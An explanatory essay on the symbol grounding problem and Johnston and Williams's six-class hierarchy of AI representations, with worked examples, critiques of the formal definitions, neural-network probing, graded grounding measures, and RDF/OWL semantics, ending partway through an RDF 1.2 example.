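# Classes of representation in artificial systems, sorted by which of their parts have meanings

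## Representations, symbols and what it is for them to have meaning

A representation is a state or structure in a system that stands for something, and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Computers that reason about the world use very different kinds of representation. A database holds records, each about one customer or one flight. A robot may plan with a three-dimensional model of the room. A neural network works with long lists of numbers, and often nobody can say what any single number means. In *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* (2009), Benjamin Johnston and Mary-Anne Williams sorted such systems into six nested classes, according to how far their parts have meanings. They were responding to an older dispute about whether the symbols inside a computer mean anything to the computer, and the classes are hard to understand without knowing about that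 dispute.

### What counts as a representation, and as its meaning

The fuel gauge in a delivery van is one of the simplest representations. The needle's position stands for the amount of fuel, and the driver consults it for that reason. A puddle of petrol under the van is also correlated with a low tank, but if nobody looks at the puddle, it only carries information and represents nothing.

Suppose the depot's computer keeps the string 007025060 for van number 7, which has 25 litres in its 60-litre tank. The program reads the string in groups of three digits and prints "refuel" when the second group falls below a quarter of the third. A representational unit is a piece of a system's state that its rules can take as input, so 025 is a unit but 0250 is not, because no rule takes those four digits together. The program is also a formal system, meaning that fixed rules act on symbols to produce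 new arrangements of them. Johnston and Williams describe a run of such a system as a grid, with time along one axis, memory addresses along the other and one symbol in each cell. This description also fits a neural network on an ordinary computer, since its numbers are stored in memory too.

A semantic interpretation maps pieces of the system's state to things, properties or situations in the world. Someone could declare that 025 stands for the pressure in the tyres, but the program's behaviour rules this out. If the digits mean litres, the message "refuel" appears exactly when the stored facts warrant it, whereas the message has nothing to do with tyre pressure. A system is semantically interpretable when what it computes agrees with what its interpreted states imply.

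Johnston and Williams give a stricter working definition. The system must reach a conclusion if and only if every symbol in the run belongs to some piece with a meaning and those meanings together entail the conclusion. They admit that this leaves out how the system uses its symbols internally. For example, a theorem prover that argues by contradiction may write a claim down only to refute it, so the same symbol can stand for a concept and for its negation. To fix this, they count the surrounding markers, which show a unit's purpose, as part of the unit. They also note that every symbol would automatically have a meaning if that meaning could be "whatever situations make the system produce it". They exclude such contrived meanings because a human observer would find them absurd. This seems right, but it makes a formal definition depend on human judgement.

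### The symbol grounding problem

The digits 025 mean litres of fuel to whoever wrote the depot program, but it is much less clear that they mean anything to the program. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, when that meaning seems to come from the people who read them. Johnston and Williams illustrate the point with a security database that contains the symbol nuclear_weapon. If a programmer renamed it waffle_blah throughout, the machine would run as before.

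Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself following rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes and giving answers that pass for a native speaker's, while understanding no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules would understand none either. Harnad's version is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A learner looks up one string of characters, finds more strings, looks those up in turn, and never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Learning Chinese this way as a second language is hard but perhaps possible, since codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by using a language they already knew and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible to learn a first language this way, and he adds in a footnote that even the entire body of Chinese literature would not be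 enough.

Defenders of symbolic models, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, because plugging a camera into a finished symbol system would not enable it to tell horses from everything else.

His argument applies to symbol systems in a strict sense, which he defines by eight criteria:

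1. The system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of tokens, never to their meanings.
5. The system works by combining and recombining tokens according to the rules.
6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are composite strings.
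8. The whole system and all its parts are semantically interpretable, so that one can systematically assign them meanings.

A thermostat fails the test. It behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it doesn't contain that rule in any form that could be used in other combinations.

The eighth criterion matters most here because, as Johnston and Williams point out, the first seven fit any programming language that can express every computation, so by themselves they exclude almost nothing that runs on a computer. The eighth separates logic programs from neural networks, because training shapes a network's inner units for performance, whether or not each one means something. The 2009 classification starts from the first seven criteria and varies the eighth.

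Harnad would have classified networks somewhat differently. He held that they also fail the seventh criterion, because their patterns of connections do not decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax. The disagreement is mostly about the level of description. Johnston and Williams consider the symbols in the computer that runs the network, while Harnad considers the network itself and regards the machinery that simulates it as irrelevant.

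The two papers differ more in the questions they address. Harnad wanted to know where meaning comes from. He thought that an engineer who cares only about performance had no reason to demand intrinsic meaning, though he suspected that grounding would help in robotics and machine vision. Johnston and Williams ask what kinds of reasoning a system can perform under different requirements on its representations. Their question is easier to test, but a machine that reasoned superbly with ungrounded symbols would settle it without explaining where meaning comes from.

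### Harnad's remedy, and the problem's return in language models

Harnad proposed to build symbols from two kinds of representation that are not symbols. An iconic representation is an analog copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sense organs. A system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are by laying their icons over each other and registering the mismatch. It cannot tell from the icons alone that either is a horse, because there are endlessly many icons and they blend into one another. For that it needs a categorical representation, which is the icon filtered down to the features that reliably separate horses from anything one might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to the output of the filter. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the filter from examples paired with names.

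On his account, neither kind means anything by itself, any more than the image in a camera does. Meaning arises when the names combine into descriptions. Given grounded names for "horse" and "stripes", a system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and the new symbol inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one.

This account depends mainly on the filter, and critics doubted that such a filter could exist. Wittgenstein's discussion of games had persuaded many that the members of a category need not share any feature. Harnad replied that people reliably sort what they see, so the members of a sensory category must share some features, and that nobody had yet searched for them properly with learning algorithms. Image classifiers have since made it seem likely that learning algorithms can find features that are good enough for sorting.

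Language models trained on text resemble the learner with the dictionary, except that they have far more text to learn from. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses the current form of the puzzle, called the vector grounding problem, which is how lists of numbers, and the text that a model computes from them, can be about anything in the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models get around the problem without solving it, because human authors, with bodies and social commitments, had already grounded the words in the training text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that patterns of co-occurrence among words match patterns of co-occurrence among things, and that such a match, if it has the right causes, is all that grounding requires. The paper offers this as an idea to take seriously and does not claim a detailed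 solution. Both positions are compatible with fluent output, so fluency can't be used to decide between them. They disagree about whether structure learned second-hand, through other people's sentences, is enough for grounding.

### Sorting by format and sorting by meaningful parts

Philosophers had sorted representations long before 2009, usually by format. John Haugeland's essay *Representational Genera* started from two broad kinds, logical (languages, calculi, program code) and iconic (pictures, maps, scale models), and considered whether distributed representation is a third. In a distributed scheme, many items share the same resources. *Distributed vs. local representation* gives the standard example of a network in which one set of connection weights stores many associations at once, and notes that Haugeland looked for the essence of distributed representation in a property other than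 this sharing.

Haugeland held that sentences and pictures have different kinds of content, contrary to the usual view that they can have the same content and differ only in how they carry it. Martin Roth explains his position in the blog post *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and a property. The content of a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background is a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, which picks out neither. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong. Turning a picture into words therefore takes background knowledge, because the content of the words is not in the picture. One commenter on Roth's post objected that a picture and a sentence can share content if "content" means the thing referred to. Haugeland had defined content differently, as the object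 as the representation shows it to be, which answers the objection but also makes his thesis depend a good deal on that definition.

Gabriel Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, puts the difference in the rule that links signs to contents. He imagines a tank that holds between 0 and 4 gallons of water and a dial with five settings to report the amount. Two people could agree on either of these codes:

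| Dial angle | Iconic code | Symbolic code |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 gallons | 4 gallons |
| 45° | 1 gallon | 2 gallons |
| 90° | 2 gallons | 0 gallons |
| 135° | 3 gallons | 3 gallons |
| 180° | 4 gallons | 1 gallon |

In the iconic code, a single rule gives the number of gallons for every sign by dividing the angle by 45. The content depends on the form of the sign, so a user who knows the first two settings can work out the third. The symbolic code lists the content of each sign separately, and knowing some entries doesn't help a user work out the others. Since both codes pair the same signs with the same contents, they can differ only in the rule that connects them. Complex representations can mix the two, as in a seating chart, where the names are symbolic and their arrangement on the page is iconic.

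Greenberg's question about format is how a sign is tied to its content. Johnston and Williams ask whether the pieces that a system's rules handle have contents at all. Every setting has a meaning in both dial codes, so the codes belong to the same class on Johnston and Williams's question, although they are at opposite extremes on Greenberg's. Photographs are harder to classify. Greenberg assigns a content to each coloured point, roughly the colour of a surface in a certain direction. Johnston and Williams say that a single pixel of a high-resolution image typically means nothing on its own and that only the whole image depicts something. The number of meaningful parts therefore depends partly on what one is willing to count as a meaning.

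Corey Maley (2023), in *Icons, magnitudes, and their parts*, doubts that parts deserve so much attention. Some analog representations have parts that also represent and others don't, and he offers a single account of both, based on the kinds of magnitude that do the representing. He may well be right about analog representation, but parts matter in a reasoning machine because its rules act on them, and a person can check or correct a single step only if the parts in that step mean something.

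### Reading the inside of a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In symbols, *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* the table of weights, *b* the list of constants and *f* the function. The list *h* is the layer's activation vector and the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps that reduce the network's errors, and normally nobody chooses what the entries of *h* should stand for. A tiny network at the depot might receive a van's fuel level, its tank capacity and the outside temperature. Its middle layer has two units. The first computes how many more litres the tank needs to be a quarter full, or zero if it needs none, and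 the second passes the temperature along. A warning lamp lights when the first number is above zero. For a van with 25 litres in a 60-litre tank on a day of 10 degrees, the activation vector is (0, 10).

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activation vectors. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, train the probe on some of the resulting vectors and test it on the rest. In the depot example, a probe would predict the temperature perfectly, but this would not show that the network uses the temperature to warn drivers. The vectors carry information about the temperature in the same way that the puddle under the van carried information. Another problem is that a powerful probe may itself compute the property from simpler information in the vector, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

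In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal state, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the output with what an interpretation predicts. Setting the depot network's second number to 30 leaves the lamp dark. Setting the first number to 5 lights the lamp, although the tank is as full as before, as the reading "litres short of a quarter" predicts. Only this kind of test shows that the network uses the information, which is part of what makes a state a representation. Interventions can still mislead, because the altered state may be one that no real input would produce, and a change without effect may only mean that another part of the network carries the same information.

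*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used causal analysis to trace grounding mainly to the middle layers. There, attention heads, components that move information between positions in the input, gather information about the surroundings from the input and use it to help predict the next words. Unlike a probe, the causal analysis gives evidence that the models use this information. The same mechanism appeared in two current designs, Transformers and state-space models, but not in one-directional LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and carries a running memory. Harnad would probably answer that surroundings described in text are only more symbols. The team's tests on multimodal dialogue, where the input includes more than language, come closer to the sensory link he asked for.

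## Six classes of system, sorted by which parts have meanings

Probes and interventions can show that some part of a system has a meaning. Johnston and Williams wanted to state in advance which parts must have one, precisely enough for proofs. They modelled their approach on complexity theory, which uses classes such as P and NP to state how hard a problem is without describing any particular program. They hoped that AI researchers could state their assumptions about representation just as briefly. In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Artificial Commonsense* (2009), Johnston presented the framework again with small corrections and challenged other researchers to find fault with it.

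### Problems, runs and interpretations

The framework begins with a set *P* of problems, each of which is a declarative sentence about the world. A system *f* solves a problem if it correctly judges whether the sentence is true. The notation *f* ⊢ *p* means that *f* believes *p*. The framework also covers robots, because "given these sensor readings, the right action now is to brake" is a sentence that is true or false. When a performance is neither a clear success nor a clear failure, Johnston and Williams split it into many yes-or-no problems and count how many the system solves.

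They take no position on what intelligence is. They treat a definition of intelligence as a collection of problem-sets, and a system meets the definition if it solves every problem in at least one set. Albert Einstein and Elvis Presley can therefore both count as geniuses, although neither could have done the other's work.

*t*(*f*, *p*) is the grid of symbols that records the run of *f* on *p*, and *a*(*f*, *p*) is the set of representational units in it, which include parts of a rule's input as well as whole inputs. An interpretation *m* assigns pieces of runs meanings from a set *U*, which contains every object, action, relation and concept, real or imaginary. A set that large raises Russell's paradox, since one can ask whether *U* is a member of itself. Johnston left this problem for later work and suggested treating an incoherent concept as just the string of words that describes it.

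Meanings for all the pieces are not enough. In Johnston's example, a program combines "horse-like" and "stripes" and gets "interrogation" instead of "zebra". Each symbol has a perfectly good meaning, but the program as a whole makes no sense. The condition *si*(*m*, *f*, *p*), which puts the authors' working definition of semantic interpretability into symbols, is supposed to exclude such cases. Pieces with meanings must cover the whole run, and their meanings must entail *p* (written ⊨) exactly when the system believes it. In the thesis, with dom(*m*) for the set of pieces that have a meaning, the condition is:

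*si*(*m*, *f*, *p*) ⇔ *t*(*f*, *p*) ⊆ ⋃dom(*m*) ∧ (*f* ⊢ *p* ⇔ {*m*(*u*) : *u* ∈ dom(*m*), *u* ⊆ *t*(*f*, *p*)} ⊨ *p*)

The meanings don't have to be true. A system with false beliefs passes as long as its conclusions follow from them.

The 2009 paper placed the brackets differently, so a run needed full coverage only when the system affirmed the sentence. A program that never affirms anything would therefore satisfy the condition with an interpretation that assigns no meanings, and would fall into the narrowest of the six classes. The thesis prevents this by requiring full coverage in every run.

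### The definitions

Every class except the two widest requires a single interpretation *m* that works for all problems, so no one can choose the meanings after seeing a particular problem.

| Class | Which parts need meanings | Condition, for every problem *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free symbolic (CFSIR) | Every single symbol | *si*(*m*, *f*, *p*), dom(*m*) ⊆ *a*(*f*, *p*), and every piece in dom(*m*) is one symbol long |
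| Symbolic (SIR) | Every symbol, alone or within a larger unit | *si*(*m*, *f*, *p*) and dom(*m*) ⊆ *a*(*f*, *p*) |
| Iconic and symbolic (ISR) | Every symbol, within a unit or within a larger whole that resembles what it means | *si*(*m*, *f*, *p*), and the pieces in dom(*m*) that are not in *a*(*f*, *p*) are iconic |
| Distributed (DR) | Every symbol, within a unit or within a whole of any kind | *si*(*m*, *f*, *p*) |
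| Unconstrained (UR) | None | None: the class is *F*, the set of all finite formal systems |
| Non-formal (NF) | None | None: the class is *F* together with *F*\* |

The set *F*\* contains systems with special symbols that connect to the environment. Johnston and Williams suggest a Turing machine with a reserved stretch of tape, where some symbols drive motors and others come from sensors.

Each class contains the one above it in the table, because each definition drops or loosens a condition. The symbolic class drops the context-free symbolic class's limit to one symbol. The iconic class includes every symbolic system because it requires resemblance only from meaningful pieces that are not units, and a symbolic system has no such pieces. The distributed class drops the resemblance requirement, and the unconstrained class drops every requirement on meaning. The non-formal class adds systems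 that are not purely formal. Every database belongs to all six classes, so the useful label for a system is the smallest class that contains it.

In the 2009 paper, the context-free symbolic class was not quite contained in the symbolic class. The definition of the context-free class lacked the clause dom(*m*) ⊆ *a*(*f*, *p*), so the symbols with meanings did not have to be units. For example, a program might store a one-symbol note that no rule ever reads. The note is not a unit, so if it has a meaning, the program could be context-free by the paper's definition and still fall outside the symbolic class. Johnston added the clause in the thesis.

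Two problems remain in the formal notation, and neither work mentions them. Read literally, the added clause is far too strong. The same interpretation must apply to every problem, but *a*(*f*, *p*) contains only pieces of the run on *p*, so every piece with a meaning would have to occur in every run. Those pieces must also cover each run completely, so all the runs would have to be identical. The clause is surely meant to apply only to pieces that occur in the run on *p*, and the same goes for the iconic condition.

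The other problem is that the paper's formula is weaker than its verbal requirement, which is that every representational unit in a symbolic system have a meaning. The formula requires only that every piece with a meaning be a unit and that such pieces cover the run. If the depot program had a second rule that looked at the last digit of 025 to round it, the lone 5 would be a unit without a meaning, so the program would satisfy the formula but not the verbal requirement.

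### Three towns in six programs

Suppose town A lies at (0, 0) on a kilometre grid, B at (3, 4) and C at (9, 12). A program of any of the six kinds can work out whether B is nearer to A than to C. By Pythagoras, B is √(3² + 4²) = 5 km from A and √(6² + 8²) = 10 km from C, so it is nearer to A.

The simplest program stores the distance between A and B as 5 in one cell, and the distance between B and C as 10 in another. A rule compares the two cells and writes "yes" in a third. Every symbol has its own meaning, and these meanings entail the answer, so the program is context-free. Johnston and Williams put ordinary databases in this class, along with the controllers of industrial robots, where each variable stands for something like the position of a joint.

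Now suppose a lake separates A from B. The road between them is 14 km long, while the road from B to C is 11 km, so B is nearer to A by air but nearer to C by road. A program for both pilots and drivers can tag each distance with *air* or *road* and use rules that take the tag, the pair of towns and the number together. The entry "A–B" then has a definite meaning only together with its tag, so the program belongs to the symbolic class. A programmer could make it context-free by renaming the entries "A–B_air" and "A–B_road". Johnston and Williams similarly split the symbol *Mouse* into *Natural_Mouse* and *Cartoon_Mouse* so that a system can represent whether a mouse speaks English. They leave open whether every symbolic system has such a translation.

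The formula allows more systems to count as context-free than their prose does. A piece of a run includes the address of each symbol, so the same symbol at two addresses counts as two pieces, and each can have its own fixed meaning. If the program always kept the air distances in one block of memory and the road distances in another, it would count as context-free without any renaming. The robot controllers depend on this, because a number in one variable means an angle and the same number in another means a distance. But *Mouse* could qualify in the same way, so whether a system counts as context-free depends partly on how it arranges its memory.

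Another program works on a scanned map with ten pixels to the kilometre, where each town is a blot of a few dozen pixels. Its rules handle single pixels, and a single dark pixel could belong to a town, a road or a printed letter. The program grows a disc around B until the disc meets another town, which happens at A after about 50 pixels, while C is about 100 pixels away. Only the blots and the disc as wholes have meanings, and they resemble what they mean. The iconic condition makes "resemble" precise. For any two wholes *i*₁ and *i*₂,

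|*rdist*(*i*₁, *i*₂) − *sdist*(*m*(*i*₁), *m*(*i*₂))| ≤ ε

where *rdist* is a computable distance between representations, *sdist* is a distance between their meanings and ε is a permitted error. For the blots, *rdist* is the number of pixels between their centres divided by ten, and *sdist* is the number of kilometres between the towns. Resemblance can be more abstract than this. Johnston and Williams also count a graph of who knows whom in an organisation as iconic.

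As an example of the distributed class, suppose a program stores the sum and the difference of each town's coordinates. B becomes 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 − 4 = −1, C becomes 21 and −3, and A stays at 0 and 0. Neither 7 nor −1 alone gives B's position east or north, but together they determine both. To compare the distances from B, the program subtracts the towns' stored numbers, squares the results and adds them, which gives 7² + 1² = 50 for A and 14² + 2² = 200 for C. Johnston and Williams's own example is a neural network trained to recognise the gender of a face. They say that its output nodes and the hidden units feeding them may together mean "facial masculinity", even if no individual hidden unit means anything.

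A network could also learn the answer directly from aerial photographs, each labelled with the right answer. It takes in pixels and outputs yes or no. If nobody finds a group of numbers inside it that stands for a town or a distance, Johnston and Williams would call it unconstrained. Their examples include networks that connect raw sensor data to motor commands, and AIξtl, a theoretical model of an agent that maximises its reward by computation, regardless of what the steps mean. They add that the best representations in such systems will probably acquire meanings in the long run, because those representations capture the environment best.

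Finally, a program could control a robot with a very long rope. The robot ties one end at B, pulls the rope tight as far as A, cuts it there and carries the free end towards C. The rope falls short, so the program answers yes. This system is non-formal because the comparison of distances happens in the rope, outside the computer. If the robot instead drove both routes and reported its odometer readings, the program would compare the distances itself, using the world only as a source of data.

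### What counts as resemblance

Neither the paper nor the thesis raises the objections that follow, which arise from testing the formulas on cases like the three towns.

The iconic condition leaves the choice of *rdist* open. Suppose a program stores the position of each town in encrypted form. We can define the distance between two ciphertexts as the distance between the positions they decrypt to. This distance is computable and matches the real one exactly, so the ciphertexts count as iconic. Yet changing one digit of a ciphertext may move a town across the map, and Johnston and Williams introduced the condition to ensure that small changes in a representation go with small changes in meaning. Any arbitrary code with a computable decoder passes in the same way if the distances between its meanings are also computable. A large error limit also makes the condition too easy to meet. No two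 of the towns are more than 15 km apart, so with ε = 15 even a "distance" that is always zero would pass.

Fixing the error limit and the distance measure beforehand would help. The natural choice is distance in pixels for marks on a map, and ordinary geometric distance, up to a constant scale, for lists of numbers. The ciphertexts would then fail. The sums and differences would still pass, because the stored pairs are a mirrored, rotated and enlarged map of the towns. They put B at √50 ≈ 7.07 from A and √200 ≈ 14.14 from C, both √2 times the true distance.

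The numbers 7 and −1 may have meanings even if they don't count as a map. In a town whose streets run only north–south and east–west, 7 is the walking distance in kilometres from A to B, and −1 means that B lies one kilometre less to the east than to the north. Each number can then be interpreted by itself, so the program that was supposed to illustrate the distributed class is context-free. A better illustration would need a thousand towns and a long list of numbers, each a random weighted sum of all two thousand coordinates. Someone could still describe what any one number means, but the description would fill pages and serve no other purpose. Naturalness is therefore a matter of degree, and the classes have sharp boundaries only once someone decides how natural a meaning has to be.

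### When the whole run has one meaning

The boundary between the distributed and unconstrained classes is even weaker. For the network that only outputs yes or no, we can say that its entire run on the photograph means "B is nearer to A than to C" if the output is yes, and the opposite if it is no. Every symbol in the run then belongs to a piece with a meaning, and this meaning entails the sentence exactly when the network outputs yes. The condition *si* therefore holds, and the network belongs to the distributed class.

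This works for any formal system, as long as its runs on different problems differ, for instance because the question is stored in memory. The two classes then merge. Johnston and Williams ban contrived meanings, but this doesn't prevent the merger, because one town being nearer than another is an ordinary situation. They also come close to doing the same thing when they let a network's outputs and hidden units, taken together, mean "facial masculinity".

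Such an interpretation is suspicious because each assignment of meaning helps answer only one question, whereas the pair (7, −1) helps answer every question about where B is. One remedy is to require that meaningful pieces recur across runs on many problems. Another is to require that the list of meanings be much shorter than the list of answers. Either would make membership in the distributed class a matter of degree.

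Johnston saw part of the danger. He admitted that the hierarchy collapses "into a single equivalence" if every system counts as interpretable because it is a model of itself. (The non-formal class would presumably stay separate, because some of its members are not formal systems.) He considered that notion of interpretation extreme, and thought the exact boundaries would not matter for any sensible one. The whole-run interpretation suggests that they do matter, because it merges two classes using only everyday meanings.

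Even the extreme notion is less far-fetched than it looks. The set *U* contains abstract things, and a neural network is an abstract mathematical object. A symbolic program that simulates the network can therefore contain a symbol that means "unit 14 has the value 0.3", which is true of the network. If we also assume that the network's output is right about the towns, these meanings entail the answer. Anyone who excludes this interpretation would have to explain why a number can be about a road but not about a network.

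### Would a wider class solve more problems?

All six programs answer the question about the towns, so their answers give no reason to prefer one class to another. Johnston and Williams call a class *C*₂ strictly more intelligent than a class *C*₁ inside it if a system in *C*₂ meets some definition of intelligence that no system in *C*₁ meets. They believe that every step of their hierarchy is strict in this sense, but they call their reasons intuitions, and Johnston's thesis still lists the proofs as future work.

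For the step from context-free to context-dependent symbols, they argue that contexts may multiply without end. One can always split *Mouse* into enough separate symbols for a known problem, but perhaps no finite list chosen in advance would be enough for all problems. For the step from symbols to icons, they rely on Harnad. They think distributed representations go beyond icons because nobody can predict some chaotic systems from their local structure, so a representation that resembles that structure would hinder more than help. Unconstrained systems might do better still, because analysing a situation into concepts can interfere with learning the right behaviour, just as people make worse decisions because they see patterns in random data. And a system that uses the physical world may succeed where no agent inside the universe could describe the universe in enough detail for a computer.

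The argument from contexts fits the definition of strictness best, because it concerns whether a finite system can exist at all. The arguments about chaos and false patterns suggest that a narrower class would perform worse or learn more slowly, but strictness requires that no system in that class succeed, however long it took to build.

This requirement is very demanding. For any finite set of problems, there is a context-free program that stores a symbol for each sentence with the correct verdict next to it. Strictness depends only on whether such a program exists, even if nobody knows how to fill in the table. Wider classes can therefore have an advantage only on infinite sets of problems, or when memory, computing time or training data is limited. The framework includes no such limits, but engineers always face them, so a version that included them would probably be more useful. Several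 of the intuitions behind the framework already sound like claims about these limits.

Johnston did consider costs when he had to choose a class for his own system, Comirit. With unlimited time and money, he wrote, one would develop non-formal systems, because that class includes everything else. With limited resources, one should weigh the likely benefits against the chance of success and the cost. He chose the iconic and symbolic class, for the following reasons:

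- Engineers can understand and debug systems whose parts have meanings, and this is the widest class for which he thought that true.
- Researchers had explored the two symbolic classes for decades without producing general intelligence, whereas they had tried the iconic and symbolic class comparatively little.
- Wider classes act like black boxes, which makes them expensive to combine with the many symbolic systems that already exist.

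This case doesn't depend on the unproven strictness claims, and Johnston conceded that a specific argument for a specific design might be more persuasive. His estimate of where success was likely now looks wrong, since large neural networks have been much more successful than hybrids of icons and symbols. The point about debugging has held up better, because finding out why a large network gave a wrong answer is still much harder than finding a misplaced town on a map.

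### Grading instead of sorting

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose measuring how well a system does on several tests of grounding instead of asking whether it is grounded. An assessor first fixes the context, the type of meaning (reference to the world, role in inference, or social norm), the disturbances the system should withstand, and the range of situations in which to judge it. Their running example is a kitchen robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl".

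The tests use a distance *d* between meanings. For the mug, *d* could measure how poorly the image region the robot picks out overlaps with the actual mug.

- Authenticity is about where the meaning comes from. The weak form requires the robot itself to contain the mechanisms that lead from words to concepts. The strong form requires that it also acquired them through learning or evolution.
- Preservation requires single words such as "red" to keep their intended meanings, with an error *d* below a stated limit.
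- Faithfulness has a correlational part and a causal part. The correlational part extends the comparison with intended meanings to whole sentences. The causal part requires an internal mechanism that the system acquired because it brought success, and the assessor measures the drop in the success rate when someone switches the mechanism off.
- Robustness requires small disturbances, such as a typing error or dimmer light, to cause only small changes in meaning. With a stated probability, a disturbance of size up to ε may shift the meaning by at most ω(ε), where ω(0) = 0.
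- Compositionality requires the meaning of a phrase to lie close to what one gets by combining the meanings of its parts. A further score, β, gives the share of new combinations that the system gets right within a tolerance.

Quigley and Maynard apply this scheme to the formal semantics that logicians use, in which an analyst stipulates what each symbol denotes. Preservation and composition are perfect by construction. But because the analyst supplies the meanings, the system fails the causal part of faithfulness, and a one-letter error can change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car". Language models have mixed results. They acquired their mechanisms in training, they match human judgments of meaning fairly well, and they tolerate ordinary typing errors but not prompts designed to mislead them. Models trained only on text lack a history of success at tasks in the world, and training on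 captioned images partly remedies this. Quigley and Maynard predict that human language does well on every test, but they present no measurements of it.

The accuracy of the scores depends on the distances used to compute them. Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two social meanings, and that they can offer little guidance on how small an error must be to be acceptable. The causal test requires access to a model's training history and a way to isolate one mechanism among billions of parameters, which is often impossible for commercial systems.

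Still, the graded tests handle some of the cases that cause problems for the six definitions. One of their categories, vectorial grounding, uses almost the same inequality as the iconic condition, but specifies in advance that the distance between representations is a norm on lists of numbers. The encrypted towns would fail it for any reasonable error limit. They would also fail the robustness test, since a small change in the ciphertext can greatly change a town's decoded position. The whole-run interpretation would get a low compositional score, because a system that represents B's position can combine it with the position of a new town D, while a list of past answers contains nothing to combine with D's position.

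But the profile cannot replace the classes. Apart from the causal test, its measurements compare the meanings a system reaches with those it should reach. Quigley and Maynard point out that these measurements cannot distinguish two systems that reach the same meanings through different internal concepts. A program with a map and a program with a table of distances could therefore get the same accuracy scores, although their rules work on very different parts, and telling them apart would require looking inside.

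## Fixed and context-dependent symbols in RDF and Cyc

Databases and logic programs are the easiest systems to interpret, because people wrote their symbols and decided what each one should stand for. Making a symbol keep the same meaning wherever it occurs is harder. Johnston classes RDF, a web standard for publishing facts, as context-free symbolic and Cyc, a hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge, as symbolic, but both classifications are debatable.

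### Facts as triples

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, publishes RDF, the Resource Description Framework. According to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), every fact takes the form of a triple with a subject, a predicate and an object:

```
:Sweden :headOfState :CarlXVIGustaf
```

Each of these names abbreviates an IRI, an identifier that looks like a web address and that anyone can reuse. A set of triples forms a graph, which claims that all its triples are true. To ask a question in SPARQL, the query language for RDF, one replaces part of a triple with a variable:

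```
SELECT ?who WHERE { :Sweden :headOfState ?who }
```

The database looks for triples that fit the pattern and returns `:CarlXVIGustaf`. It can also draw conclusions. Suppose someone adds this triple:

```
:headOfState rdfs:range :Person
```

The triple `:headOfState rdfs:range :Person` means that every object of `:headOfState` is a person. The graph therefore entails `:CarlXVIGustaf rdf:type :Person`, although nobody wrote that down. Reasoners use the rule to infer new facts, not to check existing ones, so if an editor mistakenly enters Stockholm as the head of state, a reasoner will conclude that Stockholm is a person.

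Fixed meanings make it easy to combine data. If a museum and a statistical office both use `:Sweden` for the country, a program can merge their graphs and query them together. But the W3C standard doesn't require them to use it that way, since it leaves open what most IRIs denote.

RDF fits Johnston and Williams's description of the context-free class better than it fits their formula. "Anna employs Ben" and "Ben employs Anna" contain the same three symbols, so the meanings of the symbols alone can't entail one fact without the other. An interpretation can get around this with the memory-address loophole, where `:Anna` in a certain cell means "the employer in fact 14 is Anna".

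### Where fixed meanings strain

Gustaf VI Adolf was king of Sweden until 1973. If an archive adds a triple naming him as head of state to a graph that already names the current king, a query for Sweden's head of state returns both men, and a program can't determine from the result which of them came first. W3C describes the RDF data model as atemporal, with each graph a static snapshot.

The archive could delete old triples, but it would lose the history. It could instead give each reign its own IRI and add triples for the reign's country, monarch and last year. All the symbols would then keep fixed meanings, but anyone who had written queries with `:headOfState` would have to rewrite them.

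Another problem is that two publishers often choose different IRIs for the same thing. OWL, a language for defining concepts that builds on RDF, provides the predicate `owl:sameAs` to link them. Stating that *x* is the same as *y* is a strong claim, because a reasoner may then transfer every fact about *x* to *y* and vice versa.

Suppose a theatre database has an IRI for *Hamlet*, and two libraries have IRIs for their paperback editions, one with 290 pages and the other with 410. Each librarian links the paperback to the play, because a reader who wants the play could borrow either. A reasoner will conclude that the two paperbacks are the same thing, and that *Hamlet* has both 290 and 410 pages.

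Such errors multiply because identity is transitive. If 50 identifiers correctly name one thing and 40 correctly name another, a single wrong link between the groups falsely equates 50 × 40 = 2,000 pairs. The librarians had some reason to link the editions, which are interchangeable for someone who wants to know how the play ends but not for someone who wants to cite a page. `owl:sameAs` provides no way to state the purpose.

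### Statements about statements

One way to add a time or a source is reification, which turns a statement into a thing that other statements can describe. The older form of reification spells out every part:

```
:s1 rdf:type      rdf:Statement
:s1 rdf:subject   :Sweden
:s1 rdf:predicate :headOfState
:s1 rdf:object    :GustafVIAdolf
:s1 :until        1973
```

Four triples describe the statement, and a fifth adds the date. Johnston was referring to this form when he wrote in 2009 that RDF cannot put the truth of a triple in context "without complex reification".

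RDF 1.2 allows a triple term, which is a whole triple in the object position of another triple:

```
:s1 rdf:reifies <<( :Sweden :headOfState :GustafVIAdolf )>>
:s1 :until      1973
```

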